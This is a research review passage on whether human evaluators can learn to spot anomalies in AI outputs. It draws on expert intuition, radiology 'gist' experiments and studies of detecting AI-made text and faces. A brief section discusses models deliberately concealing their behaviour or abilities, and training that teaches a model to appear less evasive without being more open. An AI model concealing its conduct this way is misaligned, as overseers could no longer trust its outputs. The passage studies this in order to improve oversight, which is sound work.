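Klein's view came from fieldwork. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently, but the commanders reported comparing options at only 16. Usually they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what to do. If they had doubts, they imagined carrying out the action, then changed or dropped it if they foresaw trouble. The researchers called this the *recognition-primed decision* model.

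The commanders' task most resembled an evaluator's when they had to notice that a situation was not what they had thought. At a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within a minute if the water was reaching the base of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. An evaluator who knows how a model usually replies has similar expectations, and may notice when a reply doesn't fit them.

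These interviews record how the commanders remembered deciding, but not how often they were right. Klein and colleagues looked first for signs of deliberate comparison, which makes it less likely that they heard only what they hoped to hear, but they had no independent record of what the commanders had been thinking. Recognition can also lead to a poor choice. One commander had to rescue a woman who was hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He rejected the standard equipment and chose a firefighter's belt, which was too big for her. She slipped through it and fell, but a crew below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he should have used a rope.

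Paul Meehl started the opposing tradition in 1954 with a review of about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also cite a later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the clinician did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

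*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows that even a crude formula can do well. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings teaching staff later gave them as graduate students. Dawes added up each student's exam score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity, weighted equally, and the total had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because its figure comes from only 23 students, all of whom had been admitted, so the weakest applicants are missing.

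Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the features they had noted did. Inconsistency is part of the problem. When another researcher built formulas to imitate the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, 26 of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists themselves, presumably because a formula treats identical cases identically. Evaluators might therefore do better to note what seems odd about a reply and add up the notes using a simple rule.

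Kahneman and Klein agreed that formulas outperform human judgement mainly where the cues are weak, because statistics can find weak regularities and a formula applies them consistently. People usually find strong cues, given enough experience and fast feedback. A formula needs the right list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change. For example, the keyword search that missed refusals in Dubois and colleagues' transcripts lacked the right list.

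They also agreed that most professionals are expert at only some parts of their work. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, an evaluator who is good at noticing stilted prose may be no better than others at noticing lies.

### What practice changes in perception

The recognition-primed model describes experts who already have a stock of patterns, while research on *perceptual learning* examines how people acquire those patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) uses the term roughly to mean long-lasting changes in perception that result from practice or experience. It gives William James's example of a person who learns to taste whether a wine came from the upper or lower half of the bottle.

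Kellman Lab's *Perceptual Learning*, a summary of one research group's work, distinguishes two kinds of change. In *discovery*, people start to pick up information they used to miss, including relationships between the parts of what they see. In *fluency*, they pick up the same information faster and with less attention. An evaluator might discover that a model always ends its answers with an offer of help, and after more practice might notice at a glance when the offer is missing.

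Perceptual learning can be surprisingly narrow. *Orientation Transfer in Vernier and Stereoacuity Training* describes an experiment in which Fiorentini and Berardi trained people to tell apart two complex patterns of vertical stripes. Their scores rose from near chance to near perfect, but the improvement disappeared when the experimenters rotated the patterns by 90 degrees.

One explanation is that practice retunes cells in the early visual areas of the brain. Each of these cells responds to a narrow range of orientations in a small part of the visual field, so retuning the cells that respond to vertical stripes does not help with horizontal ones. Another explanation, called *reweighting*, is that the cells stay the same but practice changes the weights of the connections through which their signals influence decisions. The skill then carries over to a new task only if that task relies on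 some of the same connections.

*Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* points out difficulties with both explanations. Retuning the cells could disturb ordinary vision, which needs them to be reliable, while reweighting does not seem to account for the widespread changes recorded after learning. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in perceptual learning*, argue that a full account probably has to include changes at several levels of the visual system. They add that learning does carry over when researchers design the training suitably. For instance, volunteers in *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing* improved even on Japanese characters they had not practised.

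Reading a chatbot's reply is very different from looking at stripes, but reweighting could explain why a reader who practises on one model might learn only that model's quirks. Practising on several models should encourage the reader to rely on signs the models share, if there are any.

### Putting the skill into words

When someone has a skill they can't explain, somebody else may still be able to explain it. Kahneman and Klein hold that anyone with a genuine intuitive skill is responding to cues that can, at least in principle, be specified. Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people can learn such skills only through long practice.

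They describe a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it, but researchers identified a range of cues by questioning them closely about particular cases. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, researchers created a training programme for new nurses. The programme spread widely, though that does not prove that its graduates caught more infections. Psychologists have also been able to describe how experts tell the sex of day-old chicks.

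An evaluator's written advice may leave something out, as the learners' instructions did in the letter-string experiments. But Dawes's findings suggest that someone who simply counts the written cues might do better than the expert who supplied them. Perceptual judgement would then be most useful for finding new items for a checklist, rather than for giving the final verdict.

### Four tasks for evaluators

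Nobody developed these theories with chatbots in mind, so applying them to AI outputs is inference rather than evidence. One difficulty is that models change. Kahneman and Klein cite a comparison of professions by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges and grain inspectors but poor performance among stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. He thought that experts do better when the things they judge stay the same. The signs of infection in a baby change little from year to year, but developers keep replacing their models, and a new model may lack the signs that evaluators have learned.

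AI-written prose probably does contain regular cues. Training gives a model habits of wording that recur across many replies, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, and a practised reader may pick up several of these habits at once. But readers usually get poor feedback. A teacher who suspects that a pupil used a chatbot seldom finds out for certain, and never hears about the AI-written essays that passed as the pupil's own. The teacher may therefore become as confident at spotting AI text as the typhoid doctor was at spotting typhoid. A training course can give accurate feedback because the organisers know the source of each text, but it can't stop the cues from changing. Developers remove habits that users complain about, and people who want to pass off AI text as their own can edit it or ask for a different style. Training people to spot AI text should therefore work for a while, but evaluators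 would need to keep practising on new models.

The wording of a false statement may offer no cue that it is false. A pharmacist might spot a wrong dose at once, but only by knowing the usual doses, and that knowledge would not help with a false claim about tax law. Readers without the relevant knowledge may judge the prose instead. Kahneman and Klein describe how people unwittingly replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked to guess the university grades of a student who could read fluently at age four, most people think of grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are not closely related. A reader could similarly mistake a fluent answer for a true one. People can get feedback on facts they can look up, but they mostly check statements that already seem doubtful, so they rarely learn about the convincing errors. As models improve, the obvious errors are likely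 to disappear first, which would leave evaluators with the ones that are hardest to notice.

The skill people are most likely to learn is noticing a shift in a familiar model's manner. People who use the same model every day get plenty of practice in what is normal for it, and Kahneman and Klein say that experts recognise anomalies by judging how typical and familiar something is. The cues are statistical, as in poker, so a run of overfamiliar replies may mean a lot even though a single one means little. An ordinary user may never find out whether the model changed or they had just asked it different questions. A laboratory could supply this feedback by showing evaluators replies from the old and new versions in random order and telling them after each guess which version it was. However, each update would change what counts as normal, and evaluators might not notice a gradual drift. They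 might also sense correctly that a model had changed without knowing whether it had become worse.

Deliberate concealment, in which a model hides what it is doing or what it can do, is the least promising of the four. It is unclear whether such concealment leaves consistent signs. Skill is possible even against an opponent, since Kahneman and Klein count both poker and warfare as high-validity environments. But poker players often see their opponents' cards at the end of a hand and learn whether their guesses were right. Evaluators usually learn only about concealment that failed, so they form their idea of it from the clumsiest examples. Experimenters can train a model to hide something and then tell evaluators whether they caught it, but concealment that nobody planned may look different.

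The cues to concealment may also change in response to evaluators' judgements. If developers train a model by penalising replies that evaluators find evasive, the model may learn to seem less evasive without becoming more open. Evaluators would then see fewer suspicious replies and might conclude that concealment was becoming rarer even if it was not.

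## Training experiments in medicine and other visual work

Radiologists often report that an image looks wrong before they have found the fault. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe summed up what they tell him in an interview with WBUR (2016): "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Experiments have supported them since 1975, when Kundel and Nodine showed chest X-rays to experienced radiologists for a fifth of a second. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1. Researchers have since tried to find out what radiologists respond to in so short a time, and whether people without medical training can learn to do the same.

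### What radiologists see in half a second

In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) for half a second each, then replaced each image with a blank outline. The radiologists rated how normal the case had looked and clicked on the outline where they thought the abnormality was. Their d′ was about 1, but their clicks were no more accurate than chance. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016), an account from one of the hospitals involved, reports that the radiologists had about 20 years of experience on average and correctly identified about 75% of the abnormal mammograms. With a d′ of 1, that hit rate implies that they also flagged about 37% of the normal mammograms as abnormal.

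The researchers tested which cues the radiologists were using. A mismatch between the two breasts didn't fully explain their performance, because d′ was still 0.66 when the team paired breasts from different women. The radiologists' ratings had almost no correlation with breast density, so they probably weren't just reacting to dense tissue. Fine detail mattered, as d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26 when the team blurred the images.

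When women had cancer in one breast, radiologists who saw only the other breast, which had no visible lesion, could still tell it from a healthy woman's breast with a d′ of 0.59. Small patches of tissue away from the lesion, each about an eighth of a breast, gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. If eight such patches provided independent evidence, their combined d′ would be √8 times as high, or 0.9 to 1.1, which is about what radiologists achieve with a whole image. The signal therefore seems to be spread thinly through the tissue, which would explain why radiologists can detect it without being able to locate it.

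Radiologists may detect the signal even before the disease appears. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms that doctors had reported as normal, from women who were found to have cancer at a later screening. Radiologists tend to rate such images as more abnormal than those of women who stay healthy. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, untrained people performed at chance in telling these two groups of images apart, even with unlimited time, while radiologists did about as well after half a second as after a long look.

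These results are averages over many images, and a single impression is much less trustworthy. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 radiologists and breast physicians rate the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, after seeing each image for half a second. They measured each doctor's consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Only 13 doctors reached 0.6, a common minimum for research, and none reached 0.75, the level that counts as good. Different doctors also agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.106. A majority vote can still be useful when agreement is low, as the earlier example of five judges showed, but low agreement means that a doctor who senses nothing wrong should keep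 looking.

Skill at judging images from a glance may also be separate from skill at reading them carefully. In earlier work by the same group, the radiologists who did best with half-second views were not necessarily the best at reading mammograms in the usual way. An AI laboratory that used a glance test to choose its evaluators might therefore miss some of the people who are most accurate when they read carefully.

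### Teaching novices with labels alone

Radiologists also study anatomy and disease, so their performance doesn't show that experience with images alone is enough. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) tried to produce the same ability in people with no medical training. Nineteen people began the experiment and 15 finished it, with an average age of 23.

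The training had nine phases of 720 mammograms each, and learners did at most one phase a day. At first, each mammogram stayed on the screen for up to 2.5 seconds. This time shrank as learners improved, and within four phases it was below 0.6 seconds for everyone. After each image, learners rated it from 0 (normal) to 100 (abnormal). The screen then showed whether the answer was right and whether the mammogram was normal or abnormal, but never where the abnormality was or what it looked like. Some abnormal mammograms had obvious lesions and some had subtle ones. Others had no visible lesion, because they showed the opposite breast or dated from years before the cancer became visible.

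Before the training, straight after it and again 7 to 10 days later, everyone took a test with no feedback. It consisted of 200 mammograms that never appeared in the training, each shown for half a second. The average d′ and c from these tests imply roughly the following hit and false-alarm rates:

| All 15 people | Before training | Straight after | 7 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
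| Criterion (c) | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Implied hit rate | 57% | 71% | 66% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 46% | 57% | 56% |

The hit rate rose mostly because people became readier to say "abnormal". The change in d′ was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and it had disappeared at the last test. An unbiased judge whose d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38 would go from about 55% to 57.5% correct on a balanced test, which is a small gain for nine hours of practice and about 6,500 images.

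Raat and colleagues suggest that learners may have reacted more strongly to missed cancers than to false alarms. The mix of images could also explain the shift. Because 60% of the training mammograms were abnormal, someone who favoured answering "abnormal" would have been right more often without learning anything about breast tissue.

Labels alone can work much better when the abnormality is easy to see. In a 2020 experiment by Jay Hegdé, which Raat and colleagues describe, untrained people viewed mammograms for as long as they liked and were told only whether each answer was right. They reached a d′ of 2.5 after about 600 cases. All the abnormal images had an obvious lesion, and people practised until they reached a set standard, which took between 288 and 936 cases. Four others left partway through, so the result may overstate how well the method works. Pigeons have also learned from labels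 to recognise tiny calcium deposits in patches of mammograms, though they couldn't learn to tell suspicious masses from benign ones.

### Learners and non-learners

The weak average in the mammogram study may hide large differences between people. Raat and colleagues correlated each person's d′ with the number of the training phase. The correlation was positive for nine people, whom they called learners, and negative for six, whom they called non-learners. The learners' d′ rose by a statistically significant 0.21 between the first and second tests. On mammograms with no visible lesion, they reached a d′ of 0.57, close to the 0.59 that Evans and colleagues had measured in radiologists viewing the opposite breast. However, the two experiments used different images, and the learners could already recognise such mammograms better than chance before training.

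Sorting people by their own improvement can make some of them look like learners even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose 100 evaluators, all with a true d′ of 1.37, take a test of 100 anomalous and 100 normal outputs twice and learn nothing in between. About half of them will do better the second time by luck, and their average gain in d′ will be about 0.22. Anyone who classed that half as learners would report an improvement as large as the one in the mammogram study.

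Raat and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting people by their results in the training phases and then measuring their gains on separate tests. They also simulated 1,000 groups of 15 people who answered at random and sorted them the same way. The simulated learners gained only 0.001 on average, so independent lucky guesses can't explain the result.

But real people, unlike random guessers, have good and bad days. The first test took place in the same session as the first training phase, and the second test in the same session as the last training phase. Someone who was tired in the first session and alert in the last would have tended to improve on both the training and the test, and so to count as a learner, without learning anything about mammograms. The split is also weak evidence that there are two kinds of people. If nobody's ability had changed, each person would still have had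 an even chance of a positive trend, and nine or more of the 15 would have had one about 30% of the time.

About a week after the training, the learners' gain had shrunk to 0.07, too little to distinguish from zero. Raat and colleagues take this as a sign that the learning was perceptual, since people would have remembered a simple rule. They add that radiologists' success at judging images from a glimpse depends on how many cases they read in a year, rather than on how many years they have worked. They may be right, but the scores would also have fallen if the learners had done unusually well on the second test by chance.

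People seem to differ in how fast they learn perceptual tasks. Raat and colleagues cite a study of seven such tasks in which differences between people mattered about as much as differences between tasks. To find out whether some evaluators are natural learners, a laboratory could identify the faster learners in one course of training and check whether they also learned faster in a second course with new material. Until then, it should expect the average result for everyone it trains. In the mammogram study, the figures for the whole group imply that the six non-learners' d′ fell by about 0.05.

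### New images and memorised ones

An experiment with chest X-rays produced larger gains. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained 60 novices over four consecutive days. On each trial, learners saw two X-rays side by side and tried to choose the one with a tumour. A red frame then marked the correct image, and learners clicked where they thought the tumour was. A small outline then showed its actual location. These learners received more information than those in the mammogram study, but still no description of what a tumour looks like.

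In the tests, people saw one X-ray at a time and said whether the patient had cancer, without feedback. Before training, their average d′ was indistinguishable from zero. The final experiment, with 24 people, gives the clearest measure of transfer because it showed no new image more than once. On training images, d′ rose from −0.11 to 1.14, and on new images it rose from 0.08 to 0.74. The gain on training images was nearly twice the gain on new ones, so a test using only training images would have overstated how much of the improvement carried over. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.74 gets about 64% right on a balanced test.

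The last test immediately followed the last training session, so these gains could have faded within days, as they did for mammograms. There was also no untrained group, so practice at taking the tests might account for some of the improvement. It is unlikely to account for most of it, because the images were new and the starting level was zero.

Sha and colleagues also showed people parts of the X-rays to find out what they had learned. With the tumour removed, people could still classify the training images but not new ones. They had apparently memorised incidental features, such as a slightly darker rib cage in one patient. Showing only the tumour, tightly cropped, helped little. A square four times as large, with some surrounding tissue, was enough for people to recognise tumours in new images, so they had probably learned how a tumour contrasts with the tissue next to it. This cue differs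 from the signal in mammograms, which radiologists could detect far from any lesion.

Four days of practice didn't help people detect the most subtle tumours, which are the ones a radiologist would most want help with. In new images, people flagged 66% of the most obvious tumours but only 41% of the most subtle, the same rate at which they flagged normal images.

The evidence is mixed on whether training with more varied examples helps people judge new ones. Some of the learners practised on 30 pairs of X-rays and others on 60 pairs, with half as many repetitions. The 30-pair group did better on the images they had practised, but both groups did about equally well on new ones. Sha and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 study in which novices looked for hip fractures, where a larger set of training images did improve transfer. The five best novices in that study reached about 90% accuracy,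 comparable to qualified radiologists. But fractures are easier to see, since novices could find them better than chance before any training. The researchers also, again, selected the top five by their results.

Practice on normal examples may also matter. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 untrained people took a short course on images of tissue under a microscope. They could then detect abnormal tissue better than chance after seeing an image for half a second. Part of this ability was related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like, and the researchers suggest teaching trainee radiologists and pathologists a mental template of what is normal. A course for AI evaluators could similarly begin with many ordinary replies from the model.

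The texture experiment by Hussain and Bennett shows that transfer can be complete when the new items have enough in common with the old. People who switched to new textures on the second day improved at least as much as those who kept the old set. All the textures were so faint, and appeared so briefly, that people could hardly have learned the particular features of each. They may have become more sensitive to the range of coarse detail that all the textures shared. If so, the researchers warn, the skill might not transfer to textures with finer detail. In earlier studies where people had to identify which texture they were seeing, rather than whether there was one, learning was specific to the practised textures. The analysis excludes seven of the 84 participants because they performed at chance in at least one condition, so the result applies to people who could already do the task.

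Evaluators' ability to notice that something is wrong with a reply might therefore transfer better than their ability to recognise which fault it has. This is a guess based on one experiment with visual noise, but a laboratory could test it by training some people to flag faulty replies and others to name the fault.

### Examples against rules

Nobody in these experiments received a written list of signs to look for. The most famous test of whether such instructions help comes from the poultry industry, where specialists sort newly hatched chicks by sex. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at the relevant part of each chick for less than half a second. People had long thought the skill took years of practice. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), experts claim that they often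 have no idea how they decide and simply "see" that a chick is male or female.

Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures of male and female chicks to people with no experience of sexing chicks. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a popular account of the research, reports that novices improved significantly after detailed instructions on what to look for. A judgement that feels like intuition may rest on signs that a beginner can learn from a description, as with the nurses who sensed infections. An AI laboratory should look for such signs before it spends weeks training evaluators on examples.

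The experiment doesn't show that instructions are better than an equal amount of practice with feedback. Success with 18 still pictures also doesn't prove that a novice could sort live chicks at an expert's speed. Writing the instructions required someone to know what the useful sign was. Raat and colleagues could not have written similar instructions for mammograms without a visible lesion, because researchers had not worked out which tissue features carry the signal. In such cases, labelled examples may be the only way to teach the skill.

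Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, lies between these two cases because its signs have names but can be hard to judge. Sha and colleagues note that teaching about skin cancer relies on checklists, while teachers in other branches of medicine encourage students to build a mental picture of normal and abnormal images. The best-known checklist is the ABCD criteria, which stand for asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Someone who knows that an irregular border is a bad sign still has to decide how irregular is too irregular. Most moles are slightly uneven, so a beginner who applied the list strictly could worry about many harmless ones. Photographs of harmless moles and melanomas show how much irregularity is normal.

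Xu and colleagues (2016) trained people to recognise melanoma in photographs. Sha and colleagues cite the study as evidence that perceptual learning can complement conceptual knowledge, but Raat and colleagues list it among those in which training may change how readily people report the target. A fair comparison of training with photographs and training with the ABCD criteria would therefore have to count false alarms as well as correctly identified melanomas.

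Evaluators' checklists have the same gap. An instruction to flag "evasive" replies doesn't specify how evasive a reply must be, so two people may apply it very differently. A checklist could include example replies close to the boundary, several on each side, so that evaluators learn where it lies and can still give a reason for each verdict.

### How medical images differ from model outputs

A radiologist can take in much of a mammogram at once, but a reader takes in a chatbot's reply a few words at a time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, half a second is enough for two words. A reader's impression after a paragraph or so may be the equivalent of a radiologist's first impression, and the experiments with X-rays don't test that. Mammograms all show the same part of the body, so a learner can form a fairly precise idea of what is normal, whereas a chatbot's replies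 may cover any subject in any style.

Medical images also come with more trustworthy answers. In the mammograms that Gandomkar and colleagues used, for example, a biopsy had confirmed every current cancer, and each normal image came from a woman who was still healthy at her next screening. In safety training the answer would often be an expert's opinion, so learners might become good at predicting the expert without becoming better at recognising harm.

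The laboratory tests also had a far higher proportion of abnormal cases than ordinary work does. Evans and colleagues put the prevalence of breast cancer in screening at about 0.3%, whereas 60% of the test images in the novice study were abnormal. People judge images differently when abnormal cases are rare.

Finally, a model's faults may change with each update, whereas tumours don't start to look different once radiologists have learned to recognise them. The mammogram learners lost most of their gain in about a week even though the test images stayed the same, so evaluators might need regular practice between updates too.

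## Training experiments with AI-made text, faces and photographs

Training experiments with AI-made material test whether people can tell whether AI made something, not whether they can find faults in it. But the task is more like an evaluator's work than reading X-rays is, because the material is varied and the signs are often misleading.

### Feedback without explanations

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether being told the right answers is enough to teach people to recognise AI-generated text. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text in a Czech collection that includes fiction, blogs and transcribed speech, and asked it to continue in the same manner and style. They then cut a passage of about 100 words from the continuation and a similar passage from the rest of the original. This gave them 672 pairs, each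 with a human and an AI continuation of the same text.

The 254 participants were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24. Each judged 17 randomly chosen pairs of passages, plus three pairs used as attention checks. They said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group learned after each answer whether they were right and which passage was which, while the other got their results only at the end. Neither group received advice on what to look for.

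People with feedback chose correctly in 65.1% of pairs (95% range 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for people without it. Choosing between two passages is easier than judging one alone, so these percentages slightly overstate how well people would judge single passages. Treating the share of correct pairs as an AUC gives a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. An unbiased reader with a d′ of 0.55 would get about 61% right on a balanced test that showed one passage at a time.

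The feedback group's average of 65.1% probably understates how well they were doing by the end, because it includes the early pairs, when they had received little feedback. In the statistical model, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group and showed no reliable trend in the other group. On that trend, a reader who averaged 65% would have started at about 55% and finished at nearly 75%. The actual scores varied a lot, so the final figure is uncertain, but the feedback group did consistently better in the second half.

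### A new skill or fewer mistakes

The readers initially tended to assume that a person had written the more readable passage in each pair, although they found the AI-written one easier to read about 70% of the time. Those without feedback also seemed to expect AI prose to be formal, tightly connected and heavy with nouns, and they did better when a pair fit this stereotype. A few of them were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they stuck to a strategy that favoured the wrong answer. Milička and colleagues found no such people in the feedback group, whose accuracy hardly depended on the stereotype. That group still relied on readability, but less than the readers without feedback.

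These figures imply that a reader who always attributed the harder passage to a person would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average. The readers had noticed a useful difference between the passages but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Nobody tested whether telling readers this rule would be enough to correct the mistake, and knowing it might change how they judge readability.

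It is therefore unclear how much of the gain was a new skill. A hypothetical reader might judge 72% of pairs with 65% accuracy and decide the other 28% by choosing the easier passage, which is right only 30% of the time. This reader would score about 55%, like the group without feedback. Giving up that habit would raise the score to 65% without any new knowledge of AI prose. The real readers probably both relied less on the habit and learned something new, since those with feedback kept part of the habit and still reached 65%. An experimenter could test this by telling a third group that AI text often reads more smoothly, but giving them no feedback. If they did as well as the feedback group, a single sentence in the evaluators' instructions could replace the practice.

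Feedback also changed how well confidence matched accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. Without feedback, the odds of being right fell by about 13% with each step up the confidence scale, and the most confident people were right less than half the time. With feedback, accuracy tended to rise with confidence, though the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The difference between the two trends is about three standard errors, so feedback very probably stopped people from being wrong most often when they felt most certain, but it is less clear whether it made their confidence a good guide to their accuracy.

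This matters for teachers who act only on their strongest suspicions, because those suspicions could be among their worst if they have never checked their judgement against known answers. People in both groups answered faster when they felt surer, but fast answers were not reliably more accurate than slow ones.

The experiment ended with the last pair, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. All the AI-written passages also came from one version of GPT-4o, set to choose the most likely next word every time. The prompt asked for at least 5,000 words, which may have encouraged padding. In one example from Milička and colleagues, the AI-written narrator says he is a mycologist whose life is full of mushrooms, then lists what he loves about them: their smell, shape and colours, and how they appear after rain. A learner could have done well by looking for this kind of repetition, and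 then failed with a model that repeats itself less. Testing this would have required passages from a second model.

Frequent AI users did no better than people who rarely used it, with or without feedback. Participants reported how often they used large language models but not what for, so their answers don't show who used them heavily for writing.

### Explanations and worked examples

An earlier attempt to teach the skill relied more on explanation and was less successful. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, paid online workers to read five texts and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. The texts were stories, local news articles or recipes. Untrained workers got 57.9% right when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

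Clark and colleagues then recruited new workers for the GPT-3 task and first gave each of them one of three short lessons. Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others judged three practice texts and, after each one, saw the right answer and a short explanation of the signs pointing to it. The rest saw each practice text beside one from the other source, human or machine, that began with the same prompt. They guessed which was the machine's, then read the same explanations. Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after the practice texts and 53% after the comparisons.

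When Clark and colleagues pooled stories, news and recipes, only the lesson with practice texts produced a significant gain in accuracy. No lesson produced a significant gain on any one type of text. Milička and colleagues cite the pooled result, while Clark and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy did not significantly improve across the three domains. After the practice texts, accuracy was 57% on stories, 53% on news and 56% on recipes, compared with 48%, 51% and 50% for untrained workers. The examples may have helped most with stories because they corrected a belief that machines can't be creative.

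The practice texts made workers better at telling AI text from human text, as well as more suspicious. The published figures imply that the average hit rate rose from about 36% to 50%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from about 36% to 39%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly zero to 0.27. That gain is not much smaller than the difference of 0.36 between the two Czech groups, even though 55% accuracy looks far worse than 65%. The Czech readers had the easier task of comparing two passages, and they received feedback on up to 17 pairs, while Clark and colleagues' workers had three practice texts. The languages and models also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether explanations help or hinder.

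The studies differ in what happened to confidence. Untrained workers rated about 50% of texts "definitely" human or "definitely" machine. Those who had done the practice texts did so for about 65%, but their accuracy rose by only five percentage points. A short lesson may make people overconfident, particularly if nobody corrects them afterwards, whereas the Czech readers kept finding out when they were wrong.

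The practice texts also changed what workers paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 comments from untrained workers and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. In 150 comments from workers who had done the practice texts, the figures were 33% and 50%. Content was more useful to check because GPT-3 already wrote fluently, but workers could still misjudge it. One worker, reading a story GPT-3 had written, thought a machine couldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

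### Faces with named flaws

Training with faces usually begins with a list of mistakes that image generators make. Farid's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* describes two experiments with StyleGAN2, a program that produces portraits of people who do not exist. In the first, 315 people judged 128 faces, half of them real, and got 48.2% right. In the second, 219 other people first saw examples of typical flaws, then learned after each face whether they had judged it correctly, and got 59.0% right.

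In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used faces made with the later StyleGAN3. They tested *super-recognisers*, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and controls with typical ability. The super-recognisers had scored far above average on at least three tests. In the detection task, participants saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to say whether it was real. In the discrimination task, other participants saw a real face beside an AI-made one and had to choose the AI-made one.

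The training took about five minutes. Participants looked at six AI-made faces, each with a caption describing its flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and looked at the flawed examples again. None of these faces appeared in the test. The table gives the results for super-recognisers and for controls recruited online. The false-alarm rates are estimates calculated from the average d′ and c.

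| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct choices in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |
| Controls, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Controls, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |

Only the trained super-recognisers could tell AI-made faces from real ones. The trained controls were as likely to call a real face AI-made as to recognise an AI-made one, so their judgements were no better than guesses. This difference is not visible from hit rates alone, which rose by 23 percentage points for super-recognisers and 20 for controls.

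The untrained controls did worse than guessing. Their d′ was below zero, which means that they saw a difference between real and AI-made faces but misread it, as people did with the readability of Czech prose. Psychologists call this *AI hyperrealism*. One explanation is that generators tend to produce average-looking faces, which seem familiar and therefore real. If the untrained controls had reversed all their choices in the discrimination task, they would have scored 58%, ten points more than the trained controls. Five minutes of training stopped people from being misled by the difference but did not teach them to use it correctly.

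For both groups, the gain in d′ was about half as large in the discrimination task as in the detection task. Gray and colleagues conclude that the training carries over between tasks, because participants practised only with single faces. The smaller gain suggests that it may carry over only partly, though different people did the two tasks. The researchers recruited new people for the training instead of randomly dividing one pool, but the trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower on some of the face tests than the untrained ones. Greater ability is therefore unlikely to explain their better results.

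Because everyone who trained saw the named flaws and received feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Some people may have applied a rule, such as checking the teeth, while others may have learned a cue that nobody mentioned. Farid's training has the same limitation. The eyes in StyleGAN faces are always level and the same distance apart, and a person could learn this from 128 labelled faces without being able to describe it.

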